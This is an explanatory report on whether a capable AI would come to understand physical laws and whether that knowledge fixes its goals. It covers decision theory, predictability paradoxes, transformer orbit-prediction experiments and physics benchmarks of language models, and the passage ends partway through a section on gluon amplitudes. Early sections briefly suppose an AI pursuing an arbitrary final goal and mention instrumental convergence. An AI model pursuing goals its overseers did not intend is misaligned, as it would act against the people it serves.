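# Whether a capable AI will understand the laws of nature, and whether that understanding decides what it does

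## The two questions and the terms they use

The philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) includes two separate questions about how an AI system's knowledge of nature relates to its choices. The first is whether an AI that becomes capable enough will come to understand the laws of nature, such as Newton's law of gravitation. The second is whether that understanding determines what the AI chooses to do. It is easy to confuse them by assuming that a machine that understood the world well enough would behave well as a result. This matters to AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from causing harm.

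A person's answer to one question doesn't commit them to an answer to the other. Someone may expect AI to master physics and still think it could want anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes roughly this view. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a conceivable AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and it is not obvious what fact of physics would make it stop. Someone else may also expect AI to master physics, but think that such a complete understanding of the world would include knowing what is worth doing. A third person may agree that it would include this, but think no computer will ever reach that understanding. A fourth may doubt both, believing that machines only match patterns and that knowledge never settles a choice. So if an AI discovers a new law, that is evidence about whether AI can understand the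 laws of nature, but not by itself evidence about whether that understanding decides what it does.

### Laws of nature

A law of nature is a general regularity that holds across cases and supports claims about what would happen under changed conditions. Support for such claims separates laws from accidental regularities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two sentences: all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter, and all uranium spheres are less than a mile in diameter. Both are very probably true of the whole universe, past and future. But physics would allow someone with enough gold to make a mile-wide sphere. A uranium sphere would exceed its critical mass, beyond which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, long before it reached that size. Only the uranium sentence, then, supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried. Understanding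 a law means being able to use it to answer such what-if questions, which takes more than forecasting cases like those already seen.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a regularity a law. On the governing view, laws exist in addition to the events that conform to them. *Laws of Physics* (2023), a recent defence of this view, treats the fundamental laws as primitive, meaning that they need no deeper explanation of what they are. It holds that they govern the universe without having to produce each moment from the previous one. David Armstrong's account, an older rival to the descriptive view, treats a law as a relation between properties. For example, being uranium necessitates being under a mile across, but being gold does not.

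On the descriptive view, there are only events and their patterns, and the laws are the best summary of them. In David Lewis's standard version, truths about the world can be organised into different systems of axioms and their consequences, and the laws belong to the systems that best combine simplicity with strength, meaning how much they imply. Such a system would need an extra axiom to include the gold sentence, which would add almost no strength. *Natural Laws Are Descriptions, not Rules*, an online essay defending this view, calls lawhood an honorific and asks what mechanism would let an abstract law push an electron.

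Defenders of the governing view reply by imagining a universe with only one particle, which moves forever at one metre per second. Its speed might be a law or an accident, and the events would be the same either way, so the events cannot determine the laws. Beebee (2000), in *The Non-Governing Conception of Laws of Nature*, answers that well-known examples of this type persuade only people who already think of laws as governing.

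This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because an AI that understood gravitation would answer the same what-if questions on either view. Even on the governing view, a law of nature differs from a statute, which a person can read, consider and break. A machine can neither obey nor disobey gravitation, so it can't treat gravitation as advice.

### Capability, world models and goals

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task, whatever the goals are. It is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition deliberately leaves out wisdom and good character, because if capability included wanting the right things, the question about choice would be settled by definition.

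Much of a system's capability may depend on its world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of actions. Such a model need not look like a map or a page of equations. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes an example from MacKay (1922–1987), a Scottish scientist who worked on information theory, early AI and the brain. A driver takes a car up a semicircular drive into a garage and leaves the front wheels at an angle. That angle represents the curve of the drive, because the car would roughly follow the curve back out if it reversed with its wheels in that position, yet the car contains no picture of the drive. Similarly, an AI might represent a law of motion in the numerical settings of its network without containing the law as a formula.

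A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else it wants. For Bostrom's sand-counter the count is final, while a boat to the island, a sieve and a supply of electricity are instrumental. New knowledge changes instrumental goals all the time. If the machine learns that tides carry sand away, it may acquire the goal of building a barrier, and if it learns that barriers fail in storms, it may drop that goal for another. Nobody disputes that physics affects choice in this way. The dispute is over final goals, where Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any of them. (He adds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, a claim that goes by the name of instrumental convergence.)

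### Where knowledge and goals enter a choice

Decision theory has a compact formula for how knowledge and goals combine. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

**EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)**

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values that outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds the products. It then picks the action with the highest total.

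Suppose a delivery robot can drag a crate across a frozen pond or take the long way round. It assigns a utility of 10 to a fast delivery, 6 to a slow one and 0 to a sunken crate. From the thickness of the ice, it estimates a 0.3 chance of breaking through. Crossing then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for the long way, so the robot crosses. If a better theory of how ice fractures leads it to raise that chance to 0.5, the expected utility of crossing drops to 5 and the robot takes the long way.

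A saboteur robot has the same sensors and the same improved theory, but it values a sunken crate at 10 and a delivered one at 0. The improved theory raises its expected value of crossing from 3 to 5, while the long way stays at 0, so it favors crossing more strongly. The two robots' knowledge of the laws gives them the same probabilities, P, but they do opposite things because their goals give them different values of U.

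This is an idealisation that real systems fit only roughly. A trained neural network doesn't have to contain a list of outcomes with a value for each, and no computer could calculate every consequence of every act. Bostrom allows that a very capable system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. P and U are also separate in the formula because people chose to write it that way, which isn't evidence that they are separate in every possible mind. Someone who thinks that full understanding reveals what is worth doing will say that, past a certain point, improving P also changes U. We can use the formula to state this disagreement clearly, but not to resolve it.

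### Two senses of "determine"

The word "determine" can also mislead, because one argument that relies on it seems to answer the question about choice without mentioning goals. The argument is that everything a computer does follows from the laws of physics, and a capable AI will know those laws, so the laws will determine what it chooses and it will know what they determine.

The argument uses "determine" in two senses. In the physical sense, laws determine what happens if the laws and the state of things at one time together fix the state at every later time. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, define a deterministic universe in about this way. (Whether the actual universe is deterministic is a separate question, but we can assume it is for the sake of argument.) A falling stone is subject to laws in this sense without knowing any of them. In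 the other sense, a consideration determines a choice when the agent takes it into account and acts on it, as the delivery robot does with the thickness of the ice.

The pond example shows both at once. If the robot crosses ice that is too thin, the ice breaks whether or not the robot has a theory of ice. If the robot goes around instead, it does so because it estimates that the ice would break and prefers to keep the crate dry. The estimate alone would not explain the choice, since the saboteur made the same estimate and took it as a reason to cross. The circuits that carried out both calculations were entirely physical, so being guided by reasons does not require an exception to the laws of physics.

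*Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) uses the example of a ship signalling to shore with a lamp to show how both accounts can be true of one event. A physicist could describe the wavelength and timing of the flashes so completely that someone could reproduce them exactly, and the description would leave out no extra ingredient. Yet a sailor on shore reads the same flashes as an order to put to sea. Nobody would look for the order in a gap between the flashes, or conclude from the optics that there was no order.

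### A machine that defies forecasts

Self-prediction is a good test of the distinction because a forecast fails there even though the laws fix everything. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Any programmer could build such a box, and its behavior is fully determined.

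A predictor, however powerful, cannot correctly forecast the next flash if it must enter the forecast into the box. Rummens and Cuypers explain why in a few lines. Let P be the forecast and A the act, each either 0 or 1. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the box guarantees A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. If it has a rule to enter 0 whenever it finds no answer, then everyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work out that the box will produce 1. The predictor still cannot enter 1, because the box would then produce 0.

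Some earlier writers treated this as a race that the predictor might win by calculating faster than the box. Rummens and Cuypers rule that out by setting a deadline for the forecast that leaves the box enough time to respond.

An observer can still predict what the box will do if the prediction stays out of the box. A technician in the next room who sees "green" going in, for example, can write "red" on a slip of paper and be right every time. A forecast fed into the box fails because it becomes one of the causes of the act it predicts. The box responds to the forecast as it would to a pressed switch, without weighing it, so this is a case of physical determination that involves no reasons.

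Ismael's second lesson is that the laws yield a definite future only from the *total* state of the world. However many past events a predictor lists, Newton's equations still allow an unlisted body to arrive and change the outcome. A predictor that is part of the universe cannot establish that its list is complete, so an AI could understand every law and still be unable to foresee everything.

### MacKay's argument about free choice

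MacKay thought that a human decision has something in common with the box, even in a person with no wish to be contrary. He accepted the premises of what he called the stock argument but denied its conclusion. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, quotes the argument from MacKay's 1960 paper in the journal *Mind*. According to this argument, if physical law fixes my brain processes, and my decisions can be inferred from them, then a fully informed observer could know my choice before I made it, and my sense of freedom would be an illusion due to ignorance.

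MacKay reasoned that whatever a person believes makes some difference to the state of her brain. Suppose a super-scientist writes down the exact state of the part of her brain that holds her beliefs, along with the decision that will follow from it. If she reads the page and believes it, that part of her brain changes and the description is out of date. The scientist cannot correct for this in advance, because a corrected description would not be true of her brain until she had read and believed it. So there is no complete description of her present state that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. MacKay concluded that until she decides, the outcome is "logically indeterminate" for her, though not for the scientist.

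MacKay also considered a cleverer scientist, who finds a forecast that will come true if she believes it. He agreed that she would be right to believe it, but she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. So the matter is still up to her.

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected almost at once, in an exchange that Coghill recounts, that what is true for anybody is true for everybody. If the scientist's unspoken forecast is true, it is true for the woman too, even though she would make it false by believing it. MacKay replied by changing his terms. He called the forecast "valid" for isolated observers and reserved "true" for what everyone could correctly believe. He later conceded that a man who thought he could falsify the observers' *secret* expectations would be deluding himself.

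That concession gives Williams most of what his argument needs. The argument looks weak as a defence of freedom against physical determination, because the silent observer's forecast comes true every time. Rummens and Cuypers likewise insist that nothing in their version is physically undetermined, and *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any bearing on the nature of determinism. Nor is prediction the main worry people have about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* compares the worry to finding out that one is a marionette, which would be just as alarming if nobody could predict how the strings will move.

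A narrower point about guidance survives the objection. Ismael imagines asking a forecasting machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be correct, so the facts do not constrain its answer and it has to choose one on some other basis. An AI that tried to learn what to do by calculating what the laws of physics will make it do would be in much the same position whenever the calculation depended on its own decision. It could not first work out the decision from physics and then follow it. It would have to make the decision, which requires preferences as well as knowledge of physics. The delivery robot, for example, needed its preference for a dry crate as well as its theory of ice.

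## Predicting by a law and understanding it

To choose its route, the delivery robot has to judge what the ice would do under the crate, even on days when it takes the long way round. A forecast of what will actually happen isn't enough for that. A system can forecast accurately without being able to answer such what-if questions, and experiments on planetary orbits suggest that this is true of some neural networks. It is easy to miss because the two abilities often go together.

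### Woodward's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which an explanation must answer what-if questions. The explanation combines a generalization with a statement of the actual conditions. Together, these must imply the thing explained and show how it would have been different if the conditions had been different.

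Some accurate predictors fail the second requirement. Suppose a man takes birth control pills, and someone predicts from this that he will not get pregnant. The prediction is correct, and the rule behind it (no man who takes the pills gets pregnant) has no exceptions. But he wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he isn't pregnant.

Understanding a regularity is a matter of degree, because a generalization can pass the test over a wider or narrower range of changes. Hooke's law, that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, holds until the spring is close to breaking. Newton's law of gravitation holds across an enormous range of masses and distances, but fails where the effects of general relativity become large. On Woodward's view, the generalizations that people call laws of nature are roughly those that hold over a very wide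 range and allow precise predictions.

In *Explanatory Depth*, Weslake (2010) compares three rules that predict the same future arrangement of the planets from their present positions and momenta: Newton's laws, Kepler's laws, and a bare rule that this arrangement follows whenever the planets are in exactly their present state. All three justify the prediction equally well and differ only in other cases. Weslake doesn't think the depth of an explanation depends only on the range of what-if questions it answers, because fundamental physics would then always explain best, even when the subject is the pressure of a gas. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between Kepler and Newton.

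### Kepler, Newton and a heavier Sun

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that a planet's year depends on the size of its orbit. If T is the year in Earth years and a is the planet's average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (the Earth's distance is 1), then

**T² = a³**

Mars's average distance from the Sun is 1.52 astronomical units, so Kepler's third law gives it a year of 1.88 Earth years. The law also works for Neptune, which nobody knew about in Kepler's time. We can even use it to answer some what-if questions. For example, a planet at 4 astronomical units would have a year of 8 Earth years.

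However, Kepler fitted the rule to planets that all orbit the same Sun, and it has no term for the Sun's mass. For a Sun twice as heavy, the rule either gives no prediction for the length of our year or wrongly predicts 365 days.

Newton's law does have such a term. For a circular orbit, the Sun's pull on a planet of mass m is GMm/a², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. That pull has to equal the force needed to keep the planet on its circle, which is m(2π/T)²a. The planet's mass cancels, and solving for T gives

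**T = 2π√(a³/GM)**

Kepler's rule is this formula with M held constant. Doubling M at the same orbital distance divides T by √2, so the year shrinks from 365 days to about 258.

With Newton's law, we can also tell apart questions that sound alike. The 258-day year is for an Earth circling the heavier Sun at its present distance. If the Sun's mass doubled overnight, the Earth would be moving too slowly to stay on that circle. It would fall into an ellipse that brought it as close as a third of its present distance from the Sun, and its year would be about 141 days.

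### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did will also arrive at Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They recorded each system as a list of positions, taken every week or every six months. Then they trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to predict the next position in the list.

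The transformer's forecasts were very accurate on solar systems it had not seen in training, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Since the stars differed in mass, the transformer could continue orbits around heavy stars as well as light ones. This doesn't answer the heavier-Sun question, because the part of the path that the transformer received already reflected the star's mass. We therefore can't tell from a good continuation whether the transformer works out the mass and the pull or only extends the curve.

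To find out, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. A handful of examples is always compatible with many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules over others. Someone who thinks in Newtonian terms will look for rules that involve mass, distance and velocity. The probe checks whether a network does the same:

1. The researchers pick a candidate world model and list the quantities that matter in it, which they call the state. For Newtonian orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
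2. They make up 100 small tasks. In each one, a randomly chosen formula converts the state into a single number, and the researchers supply 100 examples with the numbers filled in.
3. They train a separate copy of the network a little further on each task, a step known as fine-tuning.
4. All 100 copies predict the numbers for the same set of new orbits.
5. The researchers compare how the copies treat pairs of orbits, and set the results beside those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

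If the network relies on the state, each copy should give nearly the same number for two orbits in nearly the same state, whatever the formula was, and should usually give different numbers for orbits in very different states. The transformer instead made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

### The force laws it produced

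In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers.

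The right answer was Newton's law, that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of data, and none was close. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. Another added 8,569.2 to the distance and took the sine of the result. When the researchers ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

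Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This may be too strong. The five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from a single test set, and a formula search run on bad predictions could easily return a different meaningless formula each time. The formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it constructed five different laws.

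One could also object to the test itself, because a planet's path alone doesn't reveal the force on it. The planet's mass cancels out of its orbit, as the derivation above shows. The researchers allowed for this by supplying the true force at two moments in each test system, after which only the distance still varied. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The search then gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which does weaken with distance, but at the wrong rate.

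An experiment by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict so well without the law. They trained networks on lists of moves until the networks' predictions were nearly always legal. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, yet the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and the network seems to have kept about as much of the board as that required. Something similar may have happened with the orbits, since a network can extend a smooth curve without calculating a force.

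### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to how the transformer was set up. They added three inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the network or its training.

The first was that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with its own random code, so the network had no initial information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a chosen quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network with such a poor map can't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.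 Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

That change let small errors build up. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so the errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the Sun or flew off into space. The second bias, stability, dealt with this. During training, the researchers added random noise to the past positions so that the network would learn to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better than the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

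The network now had a good map and made good forecasts, but it still hadn't learned Newton's theory. When it had access to the previous 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. For the force, R² was only about 0.9. The network was using Kepler's description of orbits, fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and predicting that the planet would continue along it.

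The third bias was locality in time. Liu and colleagues cut the network's view of the past from 100 positions to two. Two are enough for Newton, because over a short time step Δt his law of motion gives approximately

**next = 2 × now − before − (GM × now / r³) × Δt²**

Here "now" and "before" are the planet's last two positions, measured from the Sun, and r is its current distance from the Sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its current speed, and the last adds the Sun's pull. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse by geometry. With this restriction the results reversed, and the probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 but the properties of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9.

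The Newtonian network also made less accurate long-range predictions than the networks that used more past points, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. A developer choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked a network that had not learned the force.

### What the repair shows about the failure

These results count against one reading of the earlier experiment, that transformers can't represent a force law at all. They support its more general point, that a model can predict accurately without learning the law. The people who set the two-position limit already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Vafa and colleagues mention a similar case from 2023, in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

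It is less clear that the repaired network understands gravitation in Woodward's sense. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in every orbit, so the network was never trained on a heavier Sun, and they didn't test it on one. The two-position limit also wouldn't work unchanged on the data that Vafa and colleagues used, because the stars there differ in mass. Two positions would still fix a planet's speed and direction, but the network would need at least a third to work out how sharply the planet's path will bend.

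The two teams also measured different things. A linear probe can show that a network contains a quantity, but not that the network would use it in a new task. Vafa and colleagues designed their own probe partly for this reason, and Liu and colleagues did not run that probe on the repaired network. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would work in cases far outside its training. The repaired network calculates the force in familiar orbits, but nobody has yet reported whether it can answer the heavier-Sun question.

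### Do the results apply to large language models?

The orbit networks were small, and researchers trained them only on positions. Large language models use the same basic architecture and also learn by predicting what comes next, but their training text includes physics textbooks. They can learn Newton's law and worked answers to what-if questions from that text, so they don't need to rediscover the law from orbits.

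Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three such models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions described the orbit but didn't mention that the numbers to predict were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence, especially because the researchers could not fine-tune the models and so could not run the full probe. The test also covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced these three. It does suggest that a model can fail to recognize a law in a column of figures even when the law appeared many times in its training data.

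More scale and more varied data have not clearly enabled networks that learn only from physical data to predict well outside the range of their training data. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five architectures on eight kinds of physical process. Larger models and prior training helped in some conditions but didn't reliably produce good results outside that range.

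It is hard to tell whether a language model understands a law or only recalls it, because a correct answer about a heavier Sun may come from a textbook exercise. Some researchers therefore test models in simulated worlds with altered laws, where a memorized law gives wrong answers. The results so far are mixed. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the strongest of eleven models passed only half of the worlds. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models identified the altered laws only in part. The failure to find Newton's law in orbits may not apply to language models, which can get the law in other ways. Still, success on familiar cases does not by itself show that a language model understands the law, because models can produce the same answers in very different ways.

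### Is understanding anything more than correct answers?

One response is that how a system produces its answers doesn't matter if it gets enough of them right. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defends a view of this type. It defines understanding relative to a scope, which is a set of questions and how often each comes up. A system understands the subject to the extent that it answers those questions well and avoids ridiculous answers, and it is allowed to reply that it doesn't know. For arithmetic, the scope might be every sum, difference, product and quotient of two numbers up to a million. On this view, once a system does well enough across the scope, there is no further fact about whether it really understands.

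Critics reply that the same answers can come from very different abilities. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a multiplication table, which one person may know by heart, another work out by a method, and a third read from notes. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) accepts that computers could understand things but warns against treating any list of criteria as a test, because a model might meet every criterion without understanding.

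A defender of the first view can answer much of this by asking a wider range of questions. Someone who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will fail on 347 × 86, while someone with a method won't. Similarly, Kepler's rule and Newton's law agree on every planet orbiting our Sun but differ once the questions include other stars. Woodward's test fits this approach well, since it consists of questions. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a 2024 proposal by Barman and colleagues to measure an agent's scientific understanding this way.

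There is still dispute about a system that answers every question in the widest possible scope by looking the answers up. This case is hard to construct for a law of nature, because masses and distances vary continuously and no finite table could list them all. The system would have to fill the gaps between its entries, and if it did so correctly for every mass and distance, it would be hard to say what it lacked compared with someone who uses Newton's formula.

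In practice, nobody can ask every possible question. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that we can recognize understanding only indirectly, in people as well as in machines. One sign it proposes is that the machine can see a theory's typical consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context. Another is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. Even someone who thinks that understanding consists only of correct answers therefore has a reason to care how a system arrives at them. A teacher who sees a pupil multiply by a sound method can expect the next product to be right too, but a perfect score on the 12 × 12 table, which can be memorized, wouldn't justify the same confidence.

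## Whether greater capability brings knowledge of the laws

A small network can forecast orbits without learning Newton's law, but that is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would learn. Many people expect such a system to find the laws of nature on its own. Their argument has two premises:

1. The laws are compact regularities, and data about the world contain traces of them.
2. A system that acts well in many different settings must have an accurate world model.

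They conclude that a capable enough system will find the laws, because the laws are the shortest way to make a world model accurate.

Laws are compact. A table of one planet's daily positions over a century has about 110,000 entries, three coordinates for each of some 36,500 days. Newton's law can replace nearly all of them with seven numbers: the Sun's mass, and the planet's position and velocity on the first day. A learner that favors short descriptions will therefore tend towards the law. But a given set of data may not contain traces of a law. It does so only if a different law would have made the data look different. For example, ordinary videos show no sign of the Higgs boson, which physicists detected in 2012 with a 27-kilometre particle accelerator.

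The accuracy a world model needs depends on the task. A fishing crew can work safely from a tide table without knowing what causes tides. Satellite navigation needs a more accurate model, because relativity makes the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. If engineers ignored this, positions would drift by roughly 10 kilometres a day. An engineer who had never heard of relativity could still measure the gain and subtract it, but the same correction would be wrong for a satellite in a different orbit, where the clock would run at a different rate.

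The more varied a system's tasks are, the less it can rely on fixes like this, and the more useful the law becomes. This is a good reason to accept the second premise for laws that affect practical tasks, but a weaker reason to expect the system to know the deepest laws, since no practical task yet depends on what gravity does inside a black hole.

### How much a falling apple reveals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about superintelligence, claims that a good reasoner needs very little data. Most of his essay *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story in which people work out the physics of another universe from a few images. He then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. In his view, people use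 evidence very wastefully, and the physics of our universe is not all that complicated. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann, after all, had invented the necessary geometry decades before Einstein needed it.

The blogger titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that such frames contain far too little information. A short calculation supports this. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about 2.2 centimetres by the third frame. Three heights give only one value for its acceleration, so the frames can't test whether the acceleration is constant. Under Newton's law, the pull strengthens slightly as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre, but over 2.2 centimetres that moves the apple by only about 0.025 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. The corrections from general relativity are also far too small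 for a webcam to register, so the pixels would be the same under Einstein's theory, Newton's theory, or a simple rule that everything accelerates downwards at one fixed rate.

Yudkowsky could answer that he only said the superintelligence would *consider* general relativity. A system that listed possible theories in order of simplicity would eventually reach general relativity, but it would do so even without the frames of the apple. Considering the theory is also not enough to know it, because the system would need some reason to trust it over its rivals before using it to set a satellite's clock.

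A long video of a varied scene would contain much more information than three frames, and a superintelligence would probably extract more of it than any physicist could. However, it could not extract information that the data do not contain, so the first premise of the argument holds only for data that would be different if the law in question were different.

### Laws that people already know

Language models can learn the known laws of nature from physics texts in their training data, so evidence that an AI has learned these laws does not show that it can find new ones.

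The evidence on known laws has become strong very quickly. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (February 2025) describes a test of models such as o1 and o3-mini on 57 new problems. The models left most of the research-level problems unsolved.

By October 2026 the results were very different. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while an expert in a neighboring specialty would take considerably longer. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents (language models with tools for writing and running code) and offered no hints. They graded only the final answers, which were numbers that an agent could not easily guess. The agents solved this many of the 50:

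| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Removing web search made little difference, even though many of the problems rely on formulas from specialist papers, so the models seem to have memorized much of the literature. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so gaps of a few problems may be due to chance. Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that answers leaked that way.

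Astra's score was at first nearly 90%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The researchers then showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked, found subtle errors in their own work, and accepted Astra's answer in every case. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, the score could rise but not fall. Still, an expert and a model are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by accident, so rechecking the other answers would probably have made little difference.

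Many of the problems were also what-if questions, in which contributors changed the conditions of a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem, about a string-like black hole, was set in four-dimensional spacetime, while the relevant paper had used five dimensions. Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Astra and Opus got the problem right, which is some evidence that they understood the theory and weren't only recalling the paper.

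The one problem that no agent solved reversed the task, so that agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This is closer to discovering a law than to applying one, but the problem also involved some wordplay, so one failure doesn't show much.

### Errors in the older tests

Other benchmarks had suggested that AI was much worse at physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists, mostly at Yale University, to examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. Only 19 were the model's mistakes. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was defective, and in 95 the grading method had marked a correct answer wrong. One grading program, for instance, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number.

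After the corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not exact. On Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of 202 questions, all of which the model had apparently failed. Its original score equals about 96 correct answers, which is already 82% of the 116 remaining questions. The whole increase could therefore come from the removals, and it is meaningful only if the experts were right that those questions were defective. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one.

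Some of the remaining errors came from applying a correct law in the wrong conditions. One question asked about the fragments of a projectile that explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path only while they are all in the air, and they can land at different times. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol applied this rule to the places where the fragments landed without checking whether it still held.

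### Problems that nobody has solved

Chandra and colleagues point out that before physicists have a calculation with a definite answer, they have to build theories, decide which questions are worth asking, and turn those questions into something they can calculate. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, told Understanding AI that he is about 95% done by the time he has a calculation to perform. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are weaker at these earlier steps. When asked for new problems, the agents tend to focus on uninteresting details, and when a problem proves too hard, they don't readily switch to a simpler one that is still worth solving. The researchers say this is their impression and that they haven't measured it.

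AI systems score much lower on open problems than on benchmarks with known answers. Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% judged solved by four other AI models. These judges disagreed considerably, with two counting 9 solutions as complete, one counting 13 and another 15. Without human checks, the 14% is only a rough estimate.

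### A formula for gluons

The best-documented AI contribution to new physics in 2026 concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force inside atomic nuclei. Physicists calculate the chance of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has either plus or minus helicity, depending on its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often assumed that the simplest contribution to the amplitude, called the tree-level contribution, was zero whenever exactly one gluon had minus helicity and the rest had plus.

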